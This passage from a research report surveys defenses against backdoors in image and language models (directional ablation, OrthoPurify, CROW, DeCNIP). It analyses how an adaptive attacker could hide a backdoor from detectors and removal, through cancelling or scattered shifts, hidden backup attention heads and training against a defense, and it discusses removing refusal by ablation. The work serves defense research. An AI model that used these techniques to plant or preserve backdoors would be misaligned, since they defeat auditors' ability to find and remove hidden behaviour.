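A low ASR for the original trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for other changes to a picture that produce the same result. They computed a difference-in-means direction d from clean and triggered pictures, and then adjusted the pixels of each clean picture x to increase

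J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_t) + β(φ(x)·d).

The first term rewards the classifier f for choosing the target class y_t (CE is the cross-entropy loss). The second, weighted by β, rewards activations φ(x) that lie further along the backdoor direction. No pixel could change by more than about an eighth of its full range.

The researchers tested this search on image classifiers repaired in various ways. One repair, attention distillation, reduced the original triggers' ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 7% and 10%, but the new perturbations still succeeded on 63% to 85% of images. Another, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, left the original triggers at 8% to 21% and the new perturbations at 74% to 87%. Even after the researchers fine-tuned models on the new perturbations with correct labels, another search usually found more.

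These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor remained. Small, carefully chosen changes can push almost any image classifier toward a chosen class, even one without a backdoor. On unrepaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models, a standard search without the second term already succeeded on 94% to 100% of pictures with the same limit on pixel changes. The most informative comparison would be the same search on models that never had a backdoor, but Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the original triggers. These attacks are also much less convenient than a normal trigger, since the attacker has to use the model's weights to compute a new perturbation for each picture.

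None of the repairs was directional ablation, which might do better on this test. Fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore one trigger while its later layers still respond to the backdoor direction. Ablation removes that direction, so new inputs that depend on it should also fail, though an input that reaches the target class without it could still succeed. Kim et al. and Karayalçin et al. measured the ASR only with the triggers they had used to find the directions, so neither study shows whether ablation also stops new inputs.

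### What if the defender doesn't know the trigger?

Both ablation studies assume the defender has the exact trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and present their edit as a way to study backdoors, not as a defense. Without the trigger, a defender might try ablating a direction taken from a different backdoor.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction from one backdoor and tested whether steering with it weakened others. It lowered the attack success rate by 79.8 percentage points for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and by 77.0 points for one that makes it refuse harmless ones. The reduction was 39.4 points for a backdoor that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, but only 0 and 1.9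 points for two backdoors that make the model misjudge whether a text is positive or negative.

They got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands, each with its own direction. The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and looked for the features that differed most between the two. Five features recurred across at least two of the three backdoors they started with.

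Ablating no single feature worked on every backdoor. Ablating one feature lowered the ASR of a misjudged-sentiment backdoor by 96 points but lowered the refusal backdoor's ASR by only 44. Ablating another lowered the refusal backdoor's ASR by 100 points but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have trouble choosing between the two features, because they would have no triggered prompts to test them on.

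Mahmoud and colleagues also found a backdoor that the shared features did not control. They trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then gave Israel-related answers to unrelated questions whenever the prompt contained a 2027 date. Only two features reliably affected this behavior, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

### When a probe looks for the wrong thing

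A defender may instead know what the backdoor does and look for signs of that behavior inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. It studies Gaperon-8B, a French-English model. During pretraining, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French after three particular Latin words.

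The researchers trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though the model was about to write in French. But replacing the last token's activation with one from a run with a corrupted trigger mostly prevented the switch to French, whichever layer the researchers chose. That activation therefore carried the trigger signal in a form the probes did not detect.

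Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French. This goes further than their evidence, because they found no stable direction for French in most of the layers where the probes missed the trigger. Their intervention was also much less selective than directional ablation because it replaced the whole activation. This could make the output incoherent, and they did not measure the damage systematically.

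The probes' failure doesn't imply that ablation fails, because a difference in means between triggered and untriggered prompts doesn't depend on the signal looking like French. The failure is a problem mainly for defenders who know the behavior but not the trigger.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for the same signal with sparse autoencoders. With selected features deleted from the residual stream at layer 15, triggered prompts produced French 3% of the time, down from 82%. For a second trigger, which switches the model to German, the rate fell from 92% to 0%. These edits removed sets of features, so they don't show that removing one direction would have been enough.

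A direction that detects the trigger perfectly can still be the wrong one to ablate. One feature in the attention output at layer 15 distinguished triggered prompts from the controls without error, yet deleting the selected features there did not reduce the French output at all. Deleting features at the last layer also failed, probably because the output language was already determined by then and the features only reflected it.

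Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. The best valid deletions at layer 26 reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. This test was still easier than a real audit because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to delete.

### Attackers who did not prepare for ablation

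No attacker in these studies trained a backdoor to survive the deletion of its direction. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attackers could only add examples to the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test attacks built to evade this kind of removal. The vision transformers contained standard attacks from a public collection, and Gaperon's developers planted their triggers openly for research. Ordinary training optimizes a backdoor to work when the trigger appears, but not to keep working after an edit. If one direction is enough to produce the behavior, that training does not favor learning a second.

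## Does a backdoor that escapes detection also escape ablation?

A backdoor that escapes detection does not necessarily escape ablation, because the two defenses use different comparisons. Suppose the trigger makes a model classify cars as cats. A filter such as activation clustering compares cars carrying the trigger with real cats, while a defender who knows the trigger and wants to ablate it compares the same car with and without the trigger. Making triggered cars resemble real cats to the filter does not remove the difference the trigger makes to each car.

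The derivations and numerical examples below were worked out for this report unless a source is cited. They concern what is geometrically possible, which may differ from what training produces.

### Two comparisons

Let μ_t be the average activation of clean cats (the target class) and μ_y that of clean cars. Let μ_y* be the average for the same cars with the trigger added. The gap that a filter could find in the "cat" class is

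μ_y* − μ_t = (μ_y* − μ_y) − (μ_t − μ_y).

The first bracket is the average paired difference, and the second is the ordinary difference between cats and cars. If the attacker closes the gap completely, the two are equal, so the average paired difference can't be zero at any layer where cats and cars have different averages. A defender with the trigger can compute the average paired difference.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derive a similar relation while studying how to hide private attributes in image embeddings, the activation vectors that institutions share in place of pictures. Suppose an attribute doesn't change the average embedding within either label but is more common under one label than the other. The overall averages with and without the attribute still differ, along the line joining the two labels' averages.

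Ablation is a problem for the defender because the model needs this line for its real task. Suppose triggered cars and clean cats have exactly the same distribution of activations at some layer. Any edit at that layer or later affects both in the same way, so the edited model answers "cat" equally often for both. The attack success rate (ASR) after the edit therefore equals the model's accuracy on clean cats. For example, an edit that reduces the ASR to 5% also reduces accuracy on clean cats to 5%.

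That lowers accuracy on cats, but it need not affect the other nine classes. In a balanced ten-class dataset, it reduces overall accuracy by about ten percentage points. In Tan and Shokri's pruning test, accuracy fell to about 20%, a much larger drop than overlap alone has to cause.

The defender can also edit an earlier layer. An attacker can add penalties at several depths, as Xia and colleagues did, but the input is still a picture of a car with a trigger added. The model has to turn that trigger into evidence for "cat" somewhere between the input and the layer where the overlap begins, and an edit before that point may not affect how the model classifies real cats.

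### When the averages are equal

An attacker might instead try to eliminate the average paired difference. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that two groups have the same average activation if and only if no linear classifier can tell them apart with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss. Convex losses include the logistic loss commonly used to train probes.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the averages are equal, any linear score w·h + c has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never increases the expected loss, so no linear classifier can do better than one that gives every input the same score.

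Equal averages don't mean that the trigger has left no trace. Here is an example with two inputs and two dimensions:

| Input | Clean activation | Triggered activation | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and the defender has nothing to ablate. A straight line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns expected loss, not accuracy.

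Yet both paired differences lie on the second axis, and they average to zero only because they point in opposite directions. A defender can avoid this cancellation by averaging δδᵀ, where δ is a paired difference, because δδᵀ is the same for δ and −δ. The defender then ablates the direction with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the averaged matrix has 4 in the second diagonal entry and 0 everywhere else, so that direction is the second axis. Ablating it leaves input A at (1, 0) and input B at (−1, 0), with or without the trigger.

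He and colleagues give a parallel example with random bits, in which a number is statistically independent of a private attribute but still reveals it to anyone who knows one other label. Similarly, the second coordinate in the table is 1 or −1 equally often in both groups, but it agrees with the first coordinate only when the trigger is absent.

Something similar happens with real embeddings. He and colleagues used embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung while trying to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Tubes appeared in 1,253 of the 3,196 X-rays with a collapsed lung and in 170 of the other 16,041. They applied LEACE, which makes the average embedding the same for X-rays with and without tubes while changing the embeddings as little as possible. An attacker using only the erased embeddings then did worse at identifying tubes than someone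 who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still contained detectable information about the tube.

Ablation can also remove the distinction between triggered and clean inputs without removing the planted behavior. Suppose two neurons in the next layer together compute |x − y| from the two coordinates. The result is 0 for clean inputs and 2 for triggered ones before ablation, and 1 for all inputs afterward. If later layers produce the planted behavior when the result is above 1.5, it never appears after ablation. If they produce it above 0.5, it appears on every input, so the defender has to test the edited model on clean inputs too.

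These two neurons also undo the attacker's concealment, because after them the trigger is a constant shift of 2 along one direction, which an ordinary difference in means will detect. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep the means equal at every layer the defender might check.

### Many neurons, or many directions

Spreading a backdoor over many neurons defeats pruning but not directional ablation. If the trigger adds 0.1 to each of 400 neurons, a defender who prunes has to delete all 400. But the shift is the same vector, of length 2, for every input, so directional ablation removes it in one step. Grond's resistance to pruning is therefore little evidence of whether it would resist ablation. That depends on how much its shifts vary between inputs.

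Suppose the trigger adds 2 along one of four directions at right angles to each other. The prompt determines which one, and each is equally common. The average shift is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, so it is also the unit vector r that the defender ablates. For a prompt that uses the first direction, r·(2, 0, 0, 0) = 1, and ablation leaves

(2, 0, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

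Three quarters of the signal is still there on the active direction.

With k directions, each coordinate of r is 1/√k. A shift of size a along one of them has a component of a/√k along r, so ablation subtracts a/k from every coordinate. The active direction keeps a(1 − 1/k), which is none of the original signal for k = 1, half for k = 2, and 90% for k = 10.

The attacker also needs to use the directions about equally. If a share p_i of prompts uses direction i, ablating the average direction leaves a fraction 1 − p_i²/Σp_j² of the signal on direction i. Suppose 70% of prompts use one direction and three other directions are used by 10% each. Ablation then leaves only about 6% of the signal on the common direction but 98% on each of the rare ones, so the backdoor would probably fail on the 70% of prompts that use the common direction and work on the other 30%.

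Whether a surviving signal of 1.5 is enough depends on how later layers use it. A component that adds the four coordinates gets 2 before ablation and 0 after, so ablation completely removes the signal it uses. Four separate neurons that each respond to whatever exceeds 1 give a total of 1 before ablation and 0.5 after. The attacker therefore needs a nonlinear step to read the signal, which every MLP provides, and enough margin for the backdoor to work with the weaker response.

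A defender who removes all k directions removes the signal. The defender can again use the average of δδᵀ, which has k large eigenvalues whose eigenvectors give the directions. Finding them takes at least k pairs of prompts, and in practice many more. Removing each extra direction also increases the risk of deleting something the model needs.

Abad and colleagues expect most paired differences to have a large component along their average, so they treat the average as a good summary of a trigger's effect. In the four-direction example, that component is half of each shift's length, and with 100 directions it would be a tenth. Their expectation is reasonable for ordinary backdoors, but an adaptive attacker does not have to meet it.

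Ordinary triggers that vary from picture to picture seem to cause somewhat different shifts in the early layers. Karayalçin and colleagues added a fixed vector to all tokens in the early layers of their vision transformers. This worked well for triggers with a fixed pattern but did not reproduce the full success of triggers that vary. Ablation still removed the backdoors with varying triggers, probably because the shifts had converged by the layer from which the researchers took the direction. An attacker would have to train the model to delay this convergence.

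The defender has to measure the ASR to find out whether ablation has succeeded, because a linear probe can't show this. Ablating the difference in means always makes the two averages equal, since the deleted direction is the line between them. *LEACE* proves that a new linear probe trained on the same data then can't beat a constant guess. This is true in the four-direction example even though 75% of the signal remains. He et al. make the same objection to a common privacy check on erased embeddings, where the probe fails by construction and so provides no evidence about new data.

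### What the last layer guarantees

An attacker's freedom to cancel or scatter the shift runs out at the final step. A model gives each possible answer c a score, w_c·h plus a constant, and picks the highest. As with the mislabeled cars earlier, a trigger that changes the answer from y to t has to overcome the clean input's lead for y. That lead is positive, so

(w_t − w_y)·(h_triggered − h_clean) > 0.

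If every input changes from y to t, the difference for every pair has a positive component along w_t − w_y. The differences therefore can't cancel, so the difference in means can't be zero.

The argument also works for the many language models that rescale the activation just before computing the scores. The rescaling multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain, which can be absorbed into w. It also multiplies the whole vector by a positive number, which doesn't change any signs. For a generated response, the argument applies at the first token where the triggered and ordinary responses differ.

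Abad and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They multiplied the backdoor direction by the output layer's weights and found that the direction greatly raised the target class's score and barely affected the others. In some backdoors, the link to the output begins much earlier in the network. Karayalçin and colleagues checked whether the weights of early layers write unusually strongly along each class's output vector. They easily identified the target class this way for two subtle triggers, one that warps the picture and one that reduces its color depth, but not for a patch trigger.

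The average difference between triggered and clean activations can be zero even when every attack succeeds, if the inputs start from different answers. Suppose the activation is a single number h, and the scores are −h for answer y₁, h for answer y₂, and a constant 0.5 for the attacker's target t. Clean inputs at −1 and 1 get y₁ and y₂. If the trigger moves both to 0, t wins by 0.5 to 0, but the paired differences are 1 and −1, which average to zero. A defender can prevent this by grouping pairs by their original answer, since the average within each group can't be zero. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, though, some groups may be too small to give a good estimate.

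Having a direction to ablate at the last layer doesn't make it safe to ablate. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work out what such an edit does to a language model's scores. If ℓ(h) is the list of scores for all tokens, ablating a unit direction u from an activation with d dimensions gives new scores proportional to

ℓ(h) − √d · cos(h, u) · f_u.

The vector f_u, called the footprint, contains how much u contributes to each token's score. It is the same for every text. Only the cosine changes, and it determines how strongly the edit acts.

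A direction through which the trigger raises the score of t will therefore also tend to matter when t is the right answer. For example, a backdoor might switch a model's replies from English to French. If the last-layer difference between triggered and clean prompts mostly raises the scores of French words, ablating it also lowers those scores for someone who writes in French.

Dang and Ngo measured this kind of damage for refusal, not for backdoors. Ablating the difference in means at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, a chat model, caused half of its responses to degenerate into repetition. The direction overlapped with the average activation on harmless prompts, so the edit acted on nearly all text. Removing this overlap from the direction first, much as NEEDLE does, reduced the share of degenerate responses to 1%.

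That correction protects typical text, but not a legitimate use of t whose activation has the same component along u as a triggered one. Increasing the strength doesn't help either, because it scales the wanted and unwanted effects equally. Dang and Ngo point out that if every direction that spares harmless text carries only a little of the behavior, ablating one direction can't remove the behavior without side effects.

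This guarantee doesn't hold at earlier layers. The inequality depends on the scores being a linear function of the activation, but activations at an earlier layer still pass through nonlinear layers, which can respond to differences that average to zero. A defender at the last layer is sure to find a direction, but deleting it may badly damage legitimate uses of t. At an earlier layer, the trigger and those uses may still be separate, but the attacker has more ways to hide the backdoor.

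### Signals that come back

Ablation at one layer leaves the trigger in the input, and attention can copy information from the trigger's tokens again at any later layer.

Kulumba and colleagues traced how this copying happens for the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gradually collect the trigger's words at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together account for 20% to 25%. Heads in layers 5 to 7 could still write the signal after an edit at layer 4 alone.

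In this model, the other layers apparently don't make up for the loss, since disrupting the last token's activation at any one layer mostly prevented the switch to French. But this backdoor came from ordinary training, which didn't reward recovery from edits.

Weight orthogonalization stops every layer from writing along r, but the model can still write the same information along another direction, s. An attacker could hide this backup until the defender removes r. Suppose one attention head reads the trigger's tokens and writes +1 along s, and another head in the same layer reads the signal along r and writes −1 along s. As long as the signal along r is intact, the two outputs cancel, so the trigger causes no net change along s. Once r is removed, the second head no longer writes −1, and the +1 remains.

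The defender can respond by measuring again after each edit, which is useful even without an adaptive attacker. Belrose and colleagues fit their erasers layer by layer because an edit at one layer changes what the next one receives, and Kim and colleagues also recompute activations as they edit successive layers. Against a hidden backup, the defender would also have to recompute the paired differences and repeat the whole process until the trigger has no effect, with another round for each additional backup.

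### Finding the trigger and controlling the behavior

A short calculation shows why a direction that detects the trigger can be the wrong one to ablate. Suppose a later component reads the activation through a vector w. Ablating r changes what it reads by

−(w·r)(r·h).

The factor r·h determines how well the direction detects the trigger, and w·r determines whether later components use it. If w·r is zero for all of them, ablation changes nothing, even if r·h separates triggered and clean inputs perfectly.

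Antoun and colleagues tested the two properties separately in the Gaperon models. They scored each sparse-autoencoder feature on how well it detected the trigger, then checked whether deleting features stopped the language switch and whether adding one caused the switch without the trigger. The best results for two layers of the 1B model show how little these properties need to agree:

| Trigger | Layer | Detection (F1) | Target language after adding a feature | Drop after deleting features |
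|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8 | 0.865 | 98% | 5 points |
| French | 12 | 0.221 | 28% | 2 points |
| German | 8 | 0.853 | 24% | 4 points |
| German | 12 | 0.246 | 4% | 86 points |

Features at layer 8 detected the German trigger best, but deleting features there did almost nothing. Deletion worked at layer 12, where detection was poor. For French at layer 8, adding a feature caused the behavior but deleting features didn't prevent it, which suggests the signal had another route. The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders, so they describe what was achievable at each layer, not the properties of a single feature.

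Indirect measures of importance can also mislead. A gradient-based method had identified the best French detectors at the last layer of the 8B model as drivers of the output, but deleting features at that layer failed. Dang and Ngo found a similar mismatch for refusal, where the direction that best distinguished the two groups of prompts was the least effective to ablate.

A monitor can detect a backdoor from any reliable sign of the trigger, whether or not the model uses that sign. To ablate the backdoor, a defender has to find the directions that the behavior depends on, which can only be done by deleting candidates and running the model. The table lists the geometries an attacker might choose and what a defender who knows the trigger would need in each case.

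| Geometry of the trigger's effect | What it defeats | What the defender would need |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered activations match those of the clean target class at some layer | Filters that compare inputs with the same label at that layer | An edit at an earlier layer, or a willingness to lose the target class |
| The same shift for every input, spread over many neurons | Pruning of individual neurons | One direction |
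| Shifts in opposite directions that average to zero | Linear probes and the difference in means | The main axis of the paired differences, or a later layer where the shifts agree |
| A shift along one of k directions, chosen by the input | Ablation of the average direction | All k directions, or a later layer where they converge |
| Inputs that reach the target answer from opposite sides | The overall difference in means at the last layer | A separate average for each original answer |
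| A shift along the direction that the model uses for legitimate cases of t | Ablation without side effects | An earlier layer where the trigger and legitimate cases are still separate |
| A backup that appears only after an edit | A single round of ablation | New measurements after every edit, repeated until the trigger has no effect |

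## What happens when language-model backdoors are trained against a defense?

Few researchers have trained language-model backdoors against a defense. In the clearest attempt to make a backdoor survive removal, which used image-captioning models, the backdoor survived the defense at its default setting but not at a stricter one. Other removal methods for language models have mostly been tested on ordinary backdoors. There is better evidence on hiding backdoors from detectors, but no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language-model backdoor to survive directional ablation.

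### Finding the backdoor in the weight update

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify, a defense for models that consist of an image encoder, a language model, and a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The attacker controls the adapter's fine-tuning. The defender has the fine-tuned weights, the public weights from before fine-tuning, and 64 clean examples, but doesn't know the trigger.

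Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W₀ to W. The method examines the weight update, ΔW = W − W₀, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If the layer multiplies its input by W, each term takes the input's component along v, scales it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The ten v's with the largest σ's are therefore the input directions to which the update responds most strongly.

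To estimate which directions harmless fine-tuning would have used, the defender fine-tunes the public weights on the clean examples for eight steps and takes the top ten directions of that update as well. Eight steps are enough because the main directions settle very early in training.

The defender then compares the two sets of directions by their principal angles. If V and V_b contain the suspect and benign directions as columns, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of VᵀV_b. Suppose the benign update uses the first two axes of a three-dimensional input, while the suspect update uses the first axis and (0, cos 75°, sin 75°). The principal angles are 0° and 75°, so the updates share one direction and the suspect update's second direction is mostly new.

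When Yang and colleagues compared the top five directions of backdoored and benign updates, most angles were below 30°, but one was above 70° for each of six attacks. They call such a direction "hijacked", because the backdoor has taken over a direction that fine-tuning would otherwise have used for the task. OrthoPurify collects every direction with an angle above 50° into a matrix D and computes

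W′ = W − ΔW DDᵀ.

This edit stops the fine-tuning update from responding to inputs along the hijacked directions and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas weight orthogonalization stops a matrix from producing output along a direction.

The six attacks planted the phrase "you have been hacked lol" in the model's answers. Across two models and two tasks, OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 cases. Performance on clean inputs usually changed little, though in the worst case a question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The choice of directions mattered, because removing the same number at random from the top ten left each attack with an average ASR between 37% and 71%.

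### An attacker who knows the method

Yang and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense. While planting the backdoor, this attacker adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ‖ΔW(I − V_bV_bᵀ)‖².

The expression inside the bars is the part of the update that responds to inputs outside the benign directions. A larger λ makes the backdoor rely more on directions that harmless fine-tuning would also use. In the three-dimensional example, the attacker might reduce the 75° angle to 40°, which is below the default threshold of 50°.

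The researchers ran this attack with a patch trigger on one captioning model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the ASR with no defense and after OrthoPurify at three thresholds. CIDEr measures how closely the model's captions for clean pictures match human ones (higher is better).

| Penalty λ | ASR, no defense | ASR, 50° | ASR, 30° | ASR, 20° | Caption score, no defense | Caption score, 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
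| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 112.7 | 112.2 |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% | 122.4 | 116.2 |
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 96.1% | 15.6% | 0% | 117.9 | 123.3 |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% | 122.0 | 120.3 |
| 0.26 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 21.1% | 0% | 125.4 | 116.9 |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% | 123.3 | 117.1 |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 122.8 | 116.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 118.4 | 116.0 |

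Even the smallest penalty made the default defense almost useless. The defender had to lower the threshold to 20° to remove the backdoor completely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack fails, but that is true only if the defender makes this change.

A real defender has no triggered inputs for measuring the ASR, so the researchers recommend lowering the threshold as far as performance on clean data allows. A defender who stopped at 30° could still have a backdoor that works a quarter of the time, and couldn't detect it from the caption scores. Lowering the threshold to 20° seems acceptable here, since the average caption score for penalties from 0.1 to 0.27 fell from 122.2 to 118.8.

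Above a penalty of 0.27, the backdoor stopped working even without a defense, though the model still wrote good captions. The ASR fell from 93.8% at 0.27 to 5.5% at 0.28. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, in which a backdoor needs some directions that the normal task doesn't use. They may be right, but such an abrupt drop could also mean that the model stopped learning the backdoor once the penalty outweighed the reward for learning it. An attacker who started from a working backdoor and raised the penalty gradually might get a different result.

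The penalty also doesn't quite match what the defense measures. It measures how much of the update lies outside the benign directions, whereas OrthoPurify uses only angles, which don't depend on the update's size. An attacker who penalized the angles directly might do better against the 20° threshold.

A second attack penalized the sum of the ten largest σ's to try to push the backdoor out of the top ten directions and into ones that OrthoPurify doesn't check. The largest σ fell from 3.94 to 1.46, and the backdoor still worked almost every time without a defense. But OrthoPurify at its default threshold reduced the ASR to 0% at every penalty except one, where it was 7.6%. The number of directions it flagged rose from 7 to as many as 17.

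This probably failed because the penalty shrinks the directions used for captioning along with those used for the backdoor, so their order doesn't change much. The penalty did make the repair more damaging to captioning. OrthoPurify lowered the caption score from 131.3 to 118.5 at the strongest penalty, but raised it slightly without the penalty.

These results don't transfer directly to directional ablation, since a backdoor could survive OrthoPurify and still be easy to ablate, or the reverse. OrthoPurify finds its directions by comparing weights and can remove several at once, so it doesn't depend on the trigger shifting every activation the same way. Ablating an average direction would fail if those shifts varied between inputs, but neither attack tried to make them vary.

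### A weak adaptive test

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defends a model by planting more backdoors in it. The defender trains the suspect model to answer "What can I say" whenever either of two new triggers appears, and adds a loss that pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that activations for the attacker's unknown trigger tend to join the same cluster, and that the model then tends to give the new answer instead of the attacker's. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the new triggers appear, which mostly disables the attacker's backdoor too. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across three models fell from above 94% to 4.4%.

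Lin and colleagues also describe one of their attacks as adaptive. Its planted response begins with a refusal before giving the harmful answer, to test whether the defense works when the bad behavior doesn't appear in the first few words. The defense reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 0% on Mistral-7B and from 100% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B.

This is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an informed attacker. The attack changes where the harmful text appears but does nothing to separate the old trigger's activations from the new ones, and the defense depends on the two being close. The backdoor also seems to have been easy to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left an ASR of only 7.7% on Qwen, compared with an average of 89.6% for the standard backdoors, though those used a different task. The test also had only 26 examples, so zero successes is compatible with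 a true ASR of up to about 11%.

A trigger not designed against the defense did better. It was a type of sentence structure instead of a fixed word or phrase, and its attack success rate after the defense was 23.1%.

To defeat this method, an attacker would have to prepare for training that the defender does after receiving the model. That is harder than hiding from a fixed measurement, because the attacker doesn't know which triggers the defender will add. The attacker may still be able to simulate the defense with many different triggers while planting the backdoor, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

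### Defenses that have faced only ordinary backdoors

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a trigger disturbs the way activations change from one layer to the next. They measure this with a consistency loss, the average over tokens and layers of

1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}),

where h_l is a token's activation at layer l. The defender slightly changes the input embeddings of clean text to make this loss as large as possible, then fine-tunes the model to keep the loss small despite the changes. This takes 100 clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger.

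On Llama-2-7B, CROW reduced the attack success rate of a backdoor that produces insults from 65% to 0.5%. For a targeted-refusal backdoor with the same trigger, the rate fell from 94.5% to 19.6%, or to below 3% when the researchers gave the consistency loss slightly more weight. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have trouble choosing that weight.

Min and colleagues did not test CROW against an adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it might reduce the disturbance between layers. An attacker who controls training could try this by adding CROW's consistency loss for triggered inputs. This loss would resemble the penalties that hide backdoors in image models, except that it would compare each layer with the previous one.

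CROW has performed poorly even without such an attacker. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested it on backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Across five models and four ways of planting the backdoor, CROW reduced the average ASR only from 65.2% to 44.6%. Li and colleagues used CROW's default settings, and its original tests of backdoor removal covered different behaviors. Either could explain why it did worse here than in those tests.

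Their own defense, DeCNIP, first searches for short strings of tokens that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without these strings, and scales down the weights of the neurons whose activation changes a lot, about 0.1% of all neurons. The average attack success rate fell to 2.9% for the strings found by the search and 2.5% for the original triggers.

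In one backdoored Llama-2-7B, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations toward those of harmless requests. By one of the last layers, they were more similar to the activations of harmless requests than to those of harmful requests without the trigger. Nobody had trained the backdoor to produce this overlap, which probably arose because the backdoor works by making the model treat a harmful request as an ordinary one. DeCNIP still reduced the ASR on this model from 82.4% to 10.5% for the original triggers, so this degree of overlap did not prevent removal.

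Li and colleagues ran no adaptive test either. Their method selects neurons by differences in average activation, and attackers on image models have already defeated pruning that relies on such differences, so the same attack would be natural to try here. An attacker might also target the search for trigger-like strings by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The backdoors Li and colleagues tested were far less selective, and fragments such as "Magic" often worked in place of "BadMagic".

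*BEEAR* (2024), another removal method, was tested on eight attacks with different trigger lengths, trigger positions and planted behaviors. Testing on varied attacks does not show whether the method would work against an attack designed to evade it.

### What remains untested for ablation

The best evidence that language-model attackers can adapt concerns detection. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can make backdoors hard to detect from a model's activations. Attackers who could only poison the data partly succeeded, and their backdoors became less reliable. Hiding the backdoors also lowered the model's performance on a demanding task. The paper did not test whether the hidden backdoors would survive removal by ablating a direction.

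The OrthoPurify test measures backdoor removal through the weights against an attacker who knows the defense, but it covers only one trigger, one model and one task. There are no comparable measurements for directional ablation, including NEEDLE.

A direct test would apply ablation while the attacker is still training the model. The attacker would repeatedly recompute the difference-in-means direction, delete it, and train the backdoor to work with and without the deletion. The defender would then respond, for example by removing more directions or measuring again after each edit. The OrthoPurify results show why the defender's response matters, since the same backdoor had an ASR of 95% at one threshold and 0% at another.

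## What does protecting refusal from ablation show about protecting a backdoor?

Work on refusal comes closest to testing whether a backdoor can be trained to survive directional ablation. Several groups have trained or edited chat models to keep refusing after the refusal direction is ablated. Their results suggest that whoever controls training can make a behavior survive deletion of its average direction, at least until the other side measures the direction again or searches for a better one. Backdoors differ from refusal in some ways that help the attacker and others that help the defender.

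### Why refusal is the closest comparison

In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose removal, or ablation, largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Ablation hardly changed scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga. The researchers computed each direction from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5. A defender would ablate a backdoor's direction in the same way.

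Removing refusal this way, often called "abliteration", is now common enough that developers have a reason to resist it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open models with modified safety behavior.

A developer who wants to stop users from deleting refusal from downloaded weights is in the same position as an attacker who wants to stop a defender from deleting a backdoor. The attacker might therefore copy a successful defense of refusal. To measure refusal, researchers usually report the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A low rate after ablation means that refusal survived, so it corresponds to a *high* attack success rate (ASR) for a backdoor.

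### Longer refusals

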